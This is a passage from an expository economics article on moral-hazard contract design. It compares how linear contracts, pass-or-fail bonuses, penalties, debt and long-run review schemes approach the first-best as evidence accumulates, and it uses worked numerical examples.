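| 2 | 6.5 | 10.9 | Cannot induce work |
| 3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | Cannot induce work |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.046 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.0002 | 0.32 |

With two signals, the linear contract is better than either bonus. With three, the lenient bonus is better than the linear contract, and with ten its gap is less than a twentieth of the linear contract's. The lenient bonus with ten signals pays the agent about 16.2 for passing and charges about 5.9 for failing, and fewer than one in a thousand agents who work fail. The stricter bonus is still worse than the linear contract at ten signals. With two or three, no stricter bonus is large enough to induce work, because the agent's utility can never exceed 1.

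In this example, the lenient bonus overtakes the linear contract well before the difference becomes trivial. At three signals, the linear contract's gap is more than a quarter of the first-best wage. Weaker signals would delay the change without reducing the amount of money at stake. If work raised the average signal by only 0.1, every number in the table would apply to a hundred times as many signals, so the bonus would overtake the linear contract somewhere between 200 and 300 signals.

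The bonus has a much smaller advantage when the job is easy. If work lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 0.8, the first-best wage is 1.05. With ten signals, the linear contract's gap is 0.0056, or about half a per cent of that wage. The bonus removes almost all of this gap, but an employer might reasonably ignore the saving.

The number of signals a bonus needs also depends on how similar the agent's options are. Suppose the factory worker can save effort by taking slightly less care, so that widgets pass 79% of scans instead of 80%. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.0003. To deter this shortcut, the lenient pass mark must rise from just above 40% to just above 79%, which a carefully made widget often misses unless there are a great many scans. Halving the gap eventually takes about 2,200 more scans, compared with two when the only alternative is rushing. If the worker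 can reduce effort by arbitrarily small amounts, there is no smallest shortcut to test for, and the exponential rate disappears, as Liu and colleagues show.

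## With continuous effort, why can no contract beat the 1/n rate?

When a worker can choose any level of care, pay must fall a little if measurements suggest slightly less care than intended. But measurement errors can make careful work look slightly less careful, so every contract that motivates the worker exposes them to some risk. Frick and colleagues left the case of continuous effort open. Liu and colleagues show that the ranking of the two simple contracts reverses in this case, with linear contracts achieving the best possible rate and binary contracts converging more slowly.

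### The theorems and their assumptions

The results depend on the Fisher information I, which is the variance of one signal's score at the target effort. For an inspection that the agent passes with probability p(a), the Fisher information is p′(a)²/[p(a)(1 − p(a))]. For example, if p(a) = (1 + a)/2 and the target effort is 0.6, the agent passes 80% of inspections and I is 0.25/0.16, or about 1.56.

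| Contract | Gap from the first-best |
|---|---|
| Best linear contract | Θ(1/(nI)) |
| Best binary contract | Θ(1/√(nI log n)) |
| Best contract of any form | Ω(1/(nI)) |

Liu and colleagues prove the binary result for pass-or-fail inspections with p(a) = (1 + ma)/2, where m measures how strongly effort affects the result. If m falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, I falls to 0.27, and a linear contract needs about 5.7 times as many inspections for a similar gap. A binary contract needs roughly the same increase. The number of inspections needed depends on how well each one detects small changes in effort near the target, so a camera that only exposes completely careless work is of little use.

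The theorems make the following assumptions:

- The agent is risk-averse. Each extra unit of effort costs the agent at least as much as the last, and is worth no more to the principal.
- The first-best effort lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible levels.
- Wages have a lower and an upper limit, but the range is wide enough for a flat wage to compensate the agent for any level of effort.
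- The signals are independent, and their probabilities change smoothly with effort.

The theorem for linear contracts also requires that some linear contract can induce the first-best effort within the wage limits. Its proof needs slightly more, because it assumes that IR binds. In the earlier example of a risk-neutral worker with a target of 0.6, the linear contract charged the worker 0.78 if every inspection failed. Without that charge, the same rate of pay would still induce the effort, but the worker would earn 0.96 on average for effort that costs 0.18. More inspections would not reduce this excess, and the same problem arises if the worker is slightly risk-averse. A binary contract fits within the limits more easily, because pay after a failure only has to fall to about what an idle worker would accept.

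The rates are the same whether the principal must induce the first-best effort or can accept slightly less, because small departures from that effort hardly change the principal's payoff.

### A lower limit for every contract

Let v be the agent's utility from pay under any contract, however complicated, and let a* be the target effort.

1. IC requires the agent's expected payoff, E[v | a] − c(a), to peak at a*. Expected utility from pay must therefore rise with effort at the rate c′(a*).
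2. This rate equals the covariance between v and the total score of the n signals. Effort can raise expected utility only by making well-paid results more likely, and the score measures how much more likely each result becomes.
3. The total score has variance nI, because the scores of independent signals add up.
4. The square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so c′(a*)² ≤ Var(v) × nI.

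Rearranging gives

Var(v) ≥ c′(a*)²/(nI)

This is a version of the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precisely data can reveal an unknown quantity. The steps above use utility because IC fixes the slope of expected utility, though Liu and colleagues write their proof in terms of wages. When wages are bounded, h″ stays above some positive number, so the gap is at least a positive constant times the variance of utility.

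The n signals give an estimate of effort with a standard error of about 1/√(nI). To deter the agent from working slightly less than the target, pay must vary across results that differ by about one standard error. The agent's utility therefore varies by about c′(a*)/√(nI) through luck alone. The loss from this risk is proportional to the square of that variation, so it can't shrink faster than 1/n. With only a few distinct actions, the principal can keep pay flat over this range, so the gap to the first-best can shrink exponentially.

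Suppose a factory worker chooses a level of care a between 0 and 1, at a cost of 2a². Each scan gives a reading equal to a plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so I is 1. The worker has the same attitude to risk as in the earlier factory example, so the gap is a quarter of the variance of utility. If the factory's revenue is 2.5a, the first-best level of care is 0.5, and the factory's payoff is about 0.69. The marginal cost of care at this level is 2, so the variance is at least 4/n and the gap is at least 1/n. With 100 readings, no contract that induces this level of care can have a gap below 0.01.

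Bounded wages matter because without them Mirrlees's scheme would violate the limit on the gap. In the earlier version of that scheme, lowering the cutoff from −1 to −3 raises the variance of the worker's utility from about 1.2 to 18, yet brings the principal closer to the first-best. This is possible because h is almost straight at very low utility, so even large variation there costs the principal little.

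### When a linear contract reaches the limit

The inequality becomes an equality when the agent's utility is a constant plus a multiple of the total score. In the worked example, the worker's utility is then twice the average reading, minus 0.5, and the gap is exactly 1/n. With many signals, a contract that makes pay, rather than utility, linear in the score does almost as well.

A linear contract therefore reaches the limit, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n, if the payment for each signal rises in proportion to its score, the wage limits allow these payments, and the agent does not prefer a quite different level of effort. Pass-or-fail inspections always meet the first condition, because any two payments can be written as a constant plus a multiple of the score.

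With richer signals, the choice of payments affects the gap. Suppose the noise in each reading follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. If I is still 1, each reading has a variance of 2. Paying in proportion to the average reading gives a gap of about 2/n. The factory could instead pay a fixed amount for each reading above 0.5, reducing the gap to about 1/n. Both contracts are linear, but the second gives less weight to extreme readings that are mostly noise.

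Liu and colleagues' proof settles only the rate, and no later work appears to have sharpened the constant for their general model.

### Why a single bonus is slower

With continuous effort, an agent facing a lenient pass mark has an incentive to cut back until failing becomes a real risk. Suppose the agent receives a bonus worth B units of utility if measured effort reaches a mark τ. For large n, measured effort is approximately normal, so a short calculation gives the binary rate.

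1. An agent who chooses effort a is z = (a − τ)√(nI) standard errors above the mark.
2. A little more effort raises the chance of passing at the rate √(nI) × φ(z), where φ is the standard normal bell curve. This marginal gain is greatest at the mark and almost zero far above it.
3. An agent far above the mark therefore reduces effort until the marginal gain equals the marginal cost, so B√(nI) × φ(z) = c′(a).
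4. For the equation to hold as n grows, φ(z) must shrink like 1/√n. This happens when z is about √(log n).
5. The chance of failing is then about φ(z)/z, or c′(a)/(B√(nI log n)).

The equation in step 3 also has a solution below the mark, but it is a minimum of the agent's payoff, because effort becomes more rewarding as the agent gets closer to the mark.

The variance of the agent's utility is about B² times the chance of failing. To induce the target effort, the principal sets the mark about √(log n) standard errors below that effort, which makes the variance about B × c′(a*)/√(nI log n). If the mark were much lower, failures at the target effort would be exponentially rare, but the agent would no longer choose that effort. In the worked example, with 10,000 readings, a bonus worth 0.51 and a mark of 0.3, the worker does best by choosing care of about 0.32.

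The table shows the best pass mark for inducing care of 0.5. The last column is for the contract that makes the worker's utility linear in the average reading.

| Readings | Pass mark | Chance of failing | Gap with one bonus | Gap with the nearly linear contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.427 | 23% | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.451 | 6% | 0.0040 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.478 | 1.6% | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

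The bonus does about half as well at 100 readings and a tenth as well at 10,000. But the difference in money shrinks, and by 10,000 readings the bonus costs the factory only about 0.1% of its first-best payoff.

### Why the bonus cannot be small

Since the variance is proportional to B, the principal would like to use a small bonus with a mark close to the target, but the worker may then prefer to take no care. With 10,000 readings, for example, a bonus worth 0.05 for reaching 0.5 would make the marginal gain from care equal its marginal cost at the right level of care, and the gap would be only 0.00016. But a worker who took that much care would pass only half the time, gaining 0.025 on average from care that costs 0.5.

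Any single bonus must therefore be worth at least c(a*) − c(0), the full cost of the effort, which is 0.5 in this example. Liu and colleagues use this inequality to show that the bonus cannot shrink as measurements accumulate. The nearly linear contract avoids this problem because it rewards every increase in care. Raising care from 0 to 0.5 adds 1 to expected utility, twice its cost.

A second bonus removes most of the loss. With 10,000 readings, the factory could offer a bonus worth 0.5 for an average of at least 0.46, and another worth 0.057 for at least 0.495. The worker would still choose care of 0.5, and would miss the large bonus about 3 times in 100,000. They would miss the small bonus 31% of the time, but would lose little when they did. The gap is 0.00017, compared with 0.0010 for one bonus and a minimum of 0.0001.

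The large bonus stops the worker from giving up, and the small one rewards the last bit of care. A single bonus has to do both, so the worker risks losing a large sum over a small difference in measured care. With normal readings, two well-chosen bonuses can reduce the gap to order (log n)/n or less. The binary rate is therefore slow because the contract has only two pay levels, which is little reason to reject graded bonuses.

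### Tests based on maximum likelihood

The binary theorem covers only pass-or-fail inspections, but the same reasoning applies to other signals. In *Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues consider a principal who estimates effort by maximum likelihood, as the level that would have made the observed signals most probable. The agent earns a bonus if the estimate passes a test. When the signals are normally distributed, the estimate is their average.

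Their Theorem 3.4 applies to a broad class of distributions called exponential families, which includes the normal and the binomial. It shows that some test induces the first-best effort with a variance of at most order 1/√(n log n). The proof follows the normal calculation and then bounds the error from assuming normality. A standard bound on this error is of order 1/√n, which is larger than the chance of failing that Liu and colleagues need to estimate. They therefore use a sharper bound, which accounts for the error being smaller far from the mean.

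According to the theorem, this rate is also the best possible for the class as a whole. The lower limit comes from the earlier result for pass-or-fail inspections, so it does not rule out a faster rate for other distributions in the class.

*Golden Questions* also notes that a bonus has the advantage of keeping effort close to a known mark, while effort under a linear contract is harder to control. In the worked example, suppose care costs the worker 20% more than the factory expected, but the worker still accepts the contract. With 10,000 readings, care falls from 0.5 to 0.42 under the nearly linear contract, but only to 0.499 under a bonus worth 1 with a mark of 0.476.

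However, keeping effort steady is not always efficient. When care costs 20% more, the first-best level is about 0.43, so the nearly linear contract comes closer to it. The bonus also has to be large enough to work when care costs more than expected. A bonus worth 0.51 is just enough at the expected cost, but at the higher cost the worker would give up altogether.

### Reconciling the finite and continuous results

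A model with a long finite list of actions seems to describe the same agent as a model with continuous effort. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues replace continuous effort with a grid of effort levels spaced r apart. Restricting the agent to this grid has two effects.

- The nearest grid point is at most r/2 from the first-best effort. The principal's payoff is flat near its peak, so the best result on the grid is only of order r² below the true first-best.
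- The KL divergence between neighbouring levels is about Ir²/2. A bonus therefore approaches the best result on the grid at the exponential rate, with a gap of roughly exp(−nIr²/2).

A finer grid reduces the first loss but makes neighbouring levels harder to tell apart. The total loss is smallest when r² is of order (log n)/n, and the gap is then of the same order. This rate is better than the binary rate with continuous effort but slightly worse than the linear rate.

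This calculation is a sketch rather than a theorem, because the exponential rate holds for a fixed grid and here the grid changes with n. The principal also can't achieve the result just by designing the contract as if effort came in steps, because the agent could still choose a level between two grid points and move down towards the pass mark. The calculation is relevant only if the principal can limit the agent's options, for instance by requiring one of a few standard procedures.

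Suppose the worker in the worked example can choose only effort levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. With 100 readings, the best bonus has a gap of about 0.0086, while the nearly linear contract, which can now offer a slightly weaker incentive, has a gap of 0.0081. With 1,000 readings, a bonus worth just over 0.5 has a gap of about 0.00001, and the nearly linear contract has a gap of 0.0008.

At 100 readings, the standard error of measured care is 0.1, the same as the spacing between levels. The bonus therefore starts to do better when the measurements become precise enough to separate neighbouring levels. If the levels were 0.01 apart, this would take about 10,000 readings. With fewer, the worker's choice is effectively continuous, even though the options are finite.

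### Which model fits which job?

The finite model fits jobs in which the main temptation is to skip a distinct task. A night guard either walks the round or stays in the office, and a nurse either checks a patient's wristband or doesn't. Skipping such a task reduces effort by a large amount compared with the measurement error, so a lenient test can detect it and a bonus works well.

The continuous model fits better when the agent decides how much time or attention to give. An instructor can prepare a little less for each class, and a data annotator can think carefully about a slightly smaller share of the items. Liu and colleagues measure an annotator's effort by that share and consider it unnatural to limit it to a few levels. An annotator with 1,000 items can vary the share in steps of 0.001. Even if the employer checked all 1,000 and I were 1, the standard error would be about 0.03, or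 30 times the step, so the exponential rate would have no practical relevance.

Workers in many jobs face both temptations. A cleaner, for example, can skip a room or clean every room a little less thoroughly. As the number of measurements n grows, the cost of deterring skipped rooms quickly becomes small, but the risk premium for thoroughness shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. An employer could therefore threaten dismissal for skipped rooms and reward thoroughness with pay that rises linearly with inspection results.

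The continuous model also assumes that workers know the pass mark and can judge how likely they are to reach it. A worker who only chooses between a careful routine and a quick one behaves more like the agent in the finite model, even if many levels of care are possible, so a lenient bonus may work better than the continuous theorem implies. The risk is that workers learn where the mark is and gradually reduce their effort towards the level it requires.

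## What changes when the agent cannot be fined?

Most of the contracts described so far approach the first-best by charging the agent after bad results. If pay cannot fall below zero, the principal cannot take back what the agent would have earned without effort, and the agent keeps that amount as an information rent. Under linear pay, this rent can stay the same no matter how many measurements the principal takes.

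### A rent that more checks do not remove

Suppose a warehouse worker packs a shipment, and the employer checks n of the items. Careful packing costs the worker 1 and raises the chance that each checked item is correct from 0.5 to 0.9. The worker is risk-neutral, has an outside option of zero and cannot be paid less than zero. In the first-best, the employer pays 1.

Let X be the share of checked items that are correct, and let pay be α + βX.

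1. Careful packing raises expected pay by 0.4β, so β must be at least 2.5.
2. Pay is α if no item is correct, so the floor requires α to be at least zero.
3. The cheapest linear contract therefore has α = 0 and β = 2.5. Expected pay is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25.

None of these steps depends on the number of checks. The employer pays 0.25 per correct item with ten checks and 0.025 with a hundred, so the average total is 2.25 in both cases. A careless worker would earn 1.25 on average, so a careful worker must earn an average of 1.25 more than the cost of care.

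Without the floor, the employer could set α = −1.25. A careless worker would then expect nothing and a careful one would expect 1, which is the first-best. But pay would be negative whenever fewer than half the items were correct. With ten checks, that would happen to a careful worker less than twice in 10,000 shipments, and to a careless one 38% of the time. The floor is expensive because it protects careless workers from these negative payments.

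Relaxing the floor slightly lowers the cost of the linear contract in proportion. If the employer can charge the worker up to 0.5, the contract costs 1.75. A better outside option also narrows the gap, because the employer must then pay more even in the first-best. If the worker could get 0.5 elsewhere, the first-best cost would be 1.5 and the gap would fall from 1.25 to 0.75. With an outside option of 1.25 or more, the linear contract reaches the first-best.

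### Paying for a good record

Now suppose the employer pays a bonus only if enough items are correct. Let p₁ be the chance that a careful worker earns it and p₀ the chance that a careless one does. The bonus must be 1/(p₁ − p₀), so expected pay is

p₁/(p₁ − p₀) = 1/(1 − p₀/p₁)

The table shows three pass marks for ten checks.

| Correct items needed | Careful workers who pass | Careless workers who pass | Bonus | Expected pay |
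|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 37.7% | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 93.0% | 5.5% | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 1.003 |

The lenient mark works best when the principal can fine a risk-averse agent, but it is the most expensive one here. A risk-neutral agent does not mind missing the bonus often if it is large enough, so the principal only needs to ensure that careless agents rarely earn the bonus compared with careful ones.

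No contract without fines costs less than the bonus for ten out of ten. A careless worker is (5/9)¹⁰, or 0.0028, times as likely as a careful one to have a perfect record, and this ratio is higher for every other record. Under any such contract, a careless worker therefore expects at least 0.0028 times a careful worker's pay. A careful worker must expect at least 1 more than a careless one, so a careful worker's pay must average at least 1/(1 − 0.0028), or about 1.003.

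The same argument explains why the linear contract always costs 2.25. Each payment depends on one item, and a careless worker is 5/9 times as likely as a careful one to get an item right, so the minimum is 1/(1 − 5/9) = 2.25. A linear contract adds up n such payments and never uses the stronger evidence in the whole record.

Richer signals can weaken this limit. Suppose each check gives a normally distributed reading with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for careful work or 0 for careless work. The employer could pay only for readings above 3, which careful work produces 2.3% of the time and careless work 0.13%. This contract is linear in the broad sense, because each payment depends on only one reading, and it costs about 1.06 for any n.

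The bonus for a perfect record becomes impractically large and rare as the number of checks grows. With 100 checks, the agent would receive about 37,600 once in every 37,600 shipments. Frick and colleagues call this form of contract "minimally lenient" and note that the chance of payment approaches zero as n grows. With enough checks, even slight risk aversion would make it a poor contract.

### Why risk-averse agents need a symmetric test

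Theorem 2 of Frick and colleagues covers a risk-averse agent under what they call severe limited liability. The wage floor is so high that an agent who takes the lowest-cost action and receives the lowest wage is at least as well off as one who refuses the contract, so IR adds no further constraint. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), which studies two-level pay based on a statistical test, likewise finds that only IC binds when the agent cannot be fined. The first-best also changes, because even an agent whose action is visible can take the lowest-cost action and collect the floor. The first-best wage must therefore give the agent the utility of the floor plus the extra cost of the target action over the lowest-cost one.

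The gap now has two parts, the risk premium and the rent. The risk premium depends mainly on how often a careful agent fails the test. The rent depends on how often a careless agent passes, since the principal cannot offset a false pass with a fine.

A stricter pass mark reduces the rent but increases the risk, and the slower of the two to shrink determines the rate for the whole gap. The best binary contract makes them shrink equally fast. It pays the bonus if the record is more likely under the target action than under the cheaper one. With two actions, the gap is

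exp(−n · Ch + o(n))

for both the best binary contract and the best contract of any form. Ch is the Chernoff distance. To find it, take a distribution of signals ν, compute its KL divergence from each action's distribution, and keep the larger of the two numbers. Ch is the smallest value this can take for any ν.

In the warehouse, ν is a success rate of 73.2%, which is equally unlikely to occur by chance under careful and careless packing. Ch is 0.112, while the KL divergence, which applies when fines are possible, is 0.511. Once there are many checks, each additional one therefore cuts the gap by 11% instead of 40%, and the employer needs about 4.5 times as many checks to reach a similar gap.

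Suppose the worker has the same attitude to risk as the factory worker in the earlier example, so the first-best wage is 1.25. The employer checks 50 items and pays nothing to a worker who fails.

| Correct items needed out of 50 | Careful workers who fail | Careless workers who pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Almost none | 10% | 0.172 |
| 38 | 0.10% | 0.015% | 0.0005 |
| 45 | 38% | Almost none | 0.156 |

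The best mark is 38, or 76%. It is slightly above 73.2% because a false pass costs the employer about six times as much as a false failure in this example. This difference in cost matters less as n grows, so the best mark moves towards 73.2%.

If the employer could fine the worker only 0.11 for failing, the gap at the pass mark of 30 would shrink to about a billionth. The fine would cancel what a careless worker gains from passing by luck, and a careful worker would almost never pay it.

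With more than two actions, only the lowest-cost action needs the symmetric test. Suppose the worker can also take half as much care, at a cost of 0.5, and get 70% of items right. This is harder to distinguish from careful packing than careless packing is, with a KL divergence of 0.154. But a lenient test is enough to deter it, because half-careful workers lose the 0.5 whenever they fail, so passing occasionally does not make it worthwhile. The rate is the smallest of the Chernoff distance for the lowest-cost action and the KL divergences for the other actions that cost less than full care. Here that is still the Chernoff distance for careless packing, 0.112.

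Frick and colleagues state in one sentence after the theorem that linear contracts again converge slower than exponentially in this setting, but the appendix that proves the theorem does not discuss them. With pass-or-fail checks, the cheapest linear contract for the risk-averse warehouse worker does not converge to the first-best. Its average wage approaches 4.9 as n grows, nearly four times the first-best wage. With normal readings, a linear contract can approach the first-best by paying only for more and more extreme readings as n grows.

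### Mirrlees's penalties

If the principal can impose unlimited fines, by contrast, a single measurement may be enough, as in the earlier example with a flat wage and a harsh penalty below a cutoff. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, dating from 1975) gives conditions under which contracts based on observable outcomes come arbitrarily close to the first-best.

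The idea is easiest to see when some outputs are possible only if the agent shirks. In an example from Holmström's lecture, output is effort plus luck, and luck is uniform between 0 and 1. The principal pays a flat wage but punishes any output below the first-best effort a*. An agent who chooses a* is never punished, while one who reduces effort by a small amount δ is punished with probability δ. A penalty worth c′(a*) is therefore enough to deter shirking.

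With normal noise, no result proves shirking, but very bad results come close. Let F₁ be the chance that output falls below the cutoff if the agent works, F₀ the chance if the agent shirks, and c the cost of work.

1. The penalty must be worth c/(F₀ − F₁) to deter shirking.
2. An agent who works expects to lose F₁ times this amount, which equals c/(F₀/F₁ − 1).
3. As the cutoff falls, the ratio F₀/F₁ grows without limit, so this loss, which the flat wage has to cover, approaches zero.

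The third step requires unbounded likelihood ratios, and the penalties require utility with no lower bound. Ten pass-or-fail checks in the warehouse would not give unbounded ratios, because no record is more than 5¹⁰ times as likely under careless packing as under careful packing.

Frick and colleagues' example with normal signals and a first-best wage of 16.1 would meet both requirements if pay had no floor. With one signal, the best contract linear in that signal has a gap of 12.95. A wage of 17.1 with a fine of 64 for a signal below −3 has a gap of 1.0. Lowering the cutoff to −5 and raising the fine to 148 reduces the gap to 0.14. The linear contract would need 93 signals to reach a gap that small.

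The scheme is less practical than these fines, only a few times the wage, suggest. An agent who shirks would pay the fine of 148 about three times in ten million. The fine deters shirking only because, under this utility function, paying it lowers the agent's utility by 2.8 million units. The contract therefore depends on the exact probability of events that neither side is ever likely to see. If a faulty instrument gave a reading below −5 once in a million times, regardless of effort, the agent's expected loss would be 2.8 units of utility. No wage could compensate for this, because the utility of pay in this example never exceeds 1. Courts and the agent's limited wealth also restrict fines in practice.

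In the model with constant absolute risk aversion and normal noise, Mirrlees's scheme can get arbitrarily close to the first-best if the agent chooses effort once and pay has no limits. The 1/n gap then comes entirely from restricting the contract to be linear. The gap is a fair benchmark for other contracts only when something rules out extreme penalties, such as a floor on pay or the agent's ability to watch output accumulate and adjust effort.

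*A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) adds limited liability to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, whose linear contract exposes the agent to unlimited losses. It finds that limited liability and a fixed end date together have effects that neither has alone.

### Debt and capped bonuses

Innes (1990) studied limited liability when output is money, as when an investor finances an entrepreneur. Both sides are risk-neutral, and neither side's payoff may fall as output rises. If the investor's payoff could fall, the investor might sabotage the project to avoid paying, or the entrepreneur might borrow money to inflate the reported output. If the entrepreneur's payoff could fall, the entrepreneur might destroy output.

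The bonus for ten correct items breaks this rule unless the tenth item is worth at least 2.88 to the employer. If it is worth less, an employer who checks the items would gain by finding fault with it.

Under these restrictions, Innes found that the best contract is debt, which leaves the agent everything above a fixed sum. With weaker assumptions about output, the best contract can instead be a capped bonus, which pays the agent all output up to a cap.

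- A start-up's output is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 if the founder works and 5 if not. Work costs the founder 1.5.
- A power plant produces 100 in good weather. In a storm, which is equally likely, it produces 60 if the crew has maintained it and nothing otherwise. Maintenance costs the crew 10.

| Contract | Average pay to the founder | Average pay to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | 1.5 | 10 |
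| Debt | 1.63 | 40 |
| Linear | 3 | 26.7 |
| Capped bonus | 5.48 | 20 |

The start-up is much more likely to produce very high output if the founder works, so the founder should be rewarded for very high output. In the power plant, maintenance makes no difference in good weather, so paying the crew more for an output of 100 than for 60 raises the wage bill without improving incentives.

Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, derive the best contract from a critical ratio. Making a contract slightly steeper at one level of output has a benefit, because the agent gains more from effort when output is near that level, and a cost, because the principal pays more at every higher output. The critical ratio is the benefit divided by the cost. In the best contract, the agent keeps all additional output where the ratio is above some threshold and none where it is below.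 This contract is debt if the ratio rises with luck and a capped bonus if it falls. Poblete and Spulber expect a rising ratio to be the most common case. Their condition for debt is weaker than Innes's, which requires higher output always to be stronger evidence of effort.

A linear contract is optimal if the critical ratio is constant, but so are many other contracts. The ratio is constant, for example, when effort affects only the chance that a project succeeds and not the size of a success. Every contract that pays nothing for failure and the same average amount for success then gives the same incentive at the same cost. Poblete and Spulber conclude that linear contracts are rarely optimal.

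In *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) find conditions under which a single debt contract remains optimal even if agents have private information about their costs and output. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) finds that a capacity constraint makes the best contract a mix of debt and equity, which may help explain why firms sell both.

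A contract shaped like debt also solves much of the warehouse employer's problem. With ten checks, the employer could pay 0.51 for each correct item beyond the seventh. A careful worker averages about 2.01 such items and a careless one 0.07, so expected pay is about 1.03, compared with 2.25 under the linear contract. If the threshold stays at 70% as n grows, a careless worker's expected pay shrinks exponentially, and so does the rent. A risk-averse worker's pay still varies as results fluctuate around the usual 90%, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The threshold thus restores the 1/n rate that linear pay loses when there is a floor, but it gives the worker a reason to gamble when results are close to the threshold.

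## Does a long relationship work like a large sample?

A factory can scan one widget 100 times or 100 widgets once each. Either way, careful work produces an average of 80 passes in 100 scans, with a standard deviation of 4. But rushing the single widget lowers the average to 40, a drop of ten standard deviations, while rushing one of the 100 widgets lowers it to 79.6, a tenth of a standard deviation.

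The results so far concern n signals about one choice. In a long relationship, the agent makes a new choice in each of T periods, and each choice produces its own, often weak, evidence. Such a relationship can still come close to the first-best, but mainly because the principal can spread the reward for each choice over many later periods.

### A few choices with many signals each

Frick and colleagues extend their theorem on bonuses to an agent who chooses T times. Each choice generates n/T signals, and the principal pays once, at the end. With T fixed and n growing, the gap under the best contract, and under the best binary contract, is

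exp(−(n/T) · min KL(a, a*) + o(n))

The exponential rate is the earlier one divided by T, because shirking is now hardest to detect when the agent shirks only once, which affects only n/T of the signals. If the factory divides its scans among ten widgets, each extra scan eventually cuts the gap by about 4%, compared with 32% when all the scans are of one widget.

The binary contract pays the bonus only if the worker passes a separate lenient test for every widget. A worker who sees from the scans that they failed an early test knows the bonus is lost and will rush the remaining widgets. This costs the factory little, because careful workers almost never fail. The contract therefore approaches the first-best at the same rate whether or not the worker sees past results.

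The argument fails when the agent changes effort as often as signals arrive, so that n = T. No test can then reliably detect a single lapse. For example, a worker who makes 100 widgets, each scanned once, can either take care or rush on each one. The worker in effect chooses what share to make carefully, and that choice is nearly continuous. Rushing one more widget lowers the expected pass rate by 0.004, while the standard error of that rate is 0.04.

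### Reviewing a long record

If one result is weak evidence of effort, the principal can wait and judge many together. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analyses such a scheme for a risk-averse agent who chooses the probability of success in each period and whose pay cannot be negative. Let a* be the efficient probability. The scheme has three parameters: the review length R, the margin of error B and the penalty length M.

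1. For R periods, the principal pays a fixed wage, whatever the results.
2. The principal then counts the successes. The agent passes with at least Ra* − B of them.
3. After a pass, a new review begins. After a fail, the two sides spend M periods under the best one-period contract, which is worse for both, and then start a new review.

Suppose a salesperson sees one client a day, and efficient effort wins an order 80% of the time. Each review covers 100 days, and the quota is 70 orders, which is the expected 80 minus a margin of 10. A salesperson who works efficiently every day fails about 0.6% of reviews.

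The quota leaves room for slacking. At the efficient rate, the salesperson reaches 70 orders after about 88 days and then has no reason to work until the next review. A salesperson with only 29 orders after 60 days also has no reason to work, because even 40 more would fall short of the quota. The margin limits the loss from stopping early, since anyone who meets the quota has won at least 70 orders, at most 10 below the efficient average.

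Longer reviews reduce both problems if the margin grows more slowly than R but faster than √R. For example, if the margin grows in proportion to R^0.75, it reaches about 316 orders at R = 10,000. That is about 3% of the number of days, down from 10%, but 7.9 standard deviations, up from 2.5, so an efficient salesperson almost never fails.

Radner makes the penalty proportional to R and shows that the agent's best response is then nearly efficient.

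1. The agent could work efficiently throughout and almost always pass, so the best response must earn at least nearly the efficient payoff.
2. An agent who often failed would spend too much time in penalty phases to earn that much.
3. The agent therefore nearly always passes, which guarantees the principal nearly the efficient number of successes.

The right review length can bring the outcome as close to efficiency as desired, provided both sides are patient enough. Patience matters because the punishment for slacking today may not come until the review ends. The scheme needs no binding long-term contract. A principal who saw the salesperson slacking might want to end the review early, but the salesperson can deter this by threatening a long phase of minimal cooperation.

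Earlier work assumed that the parties do not discount the future. Radner recounts that his 1981 paper obtained approximate efficiency in long but finite relationships, and that Rubinstein and Yaari (1983) took a similar approach to repeated insurance contracts. Without discounting, progressively longer reviews can achieve exact efficiency.

Radner's 1985 theorem proves convergence but not how fast it happens, and the scheme it uses is not the best available. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of successes above the quota, to discourage coasting, and lengthening the penalty as the shortfall grows, to discourage giving up.

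A running score avoids fixed review dates. Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, describes a manager who receives a constant wage and starts with a reserve that exists only on paper. Profits above a target add to the reserve, shortfalls reduce it, and the owner dismisses the manager when it runs out. In a continuous-time version by Dutta and Radner, a manager with two effort levels chooses high effort while the reserve is below a critical level and low effort above it. More patient managers build up a larger reserve before they reduce effort. Dutta and Radner (1994), in *Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes*, characterise the best scheme and how fast it approaches efficiency as the manager's discount rate approaches zero. This rate of approach describes the effect of patience, with the quality of the evidence held fixed.

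### How fast patience closes the gap

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find limits that apply to reviews, running scores and any other scheme in a broad class of repeated problems. Let δ be the discount factor, so a payoff next period is worth δ times the same payoff now. Payoffs are averages over the whole relationship. They assume that every signal is possible under every action and that extremely strong evidence is rare.

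The rate depends on the shape of the set of possible payoffs for the principal and agent. The boundary of this set is typically smooth when pay and effort can vary continuously, but it has corners when the agent's actions and the principal's possible payments both come from short lists. The table gives the smallest gap in each case, leaving out constant factors.

| δ | Smooth boundary: 1 − δ | Corner, agent sees results: √(1 − δ) | Corner, results hidden: √((1 − δ)/log(1/(1 − δ))) |
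|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.047 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |

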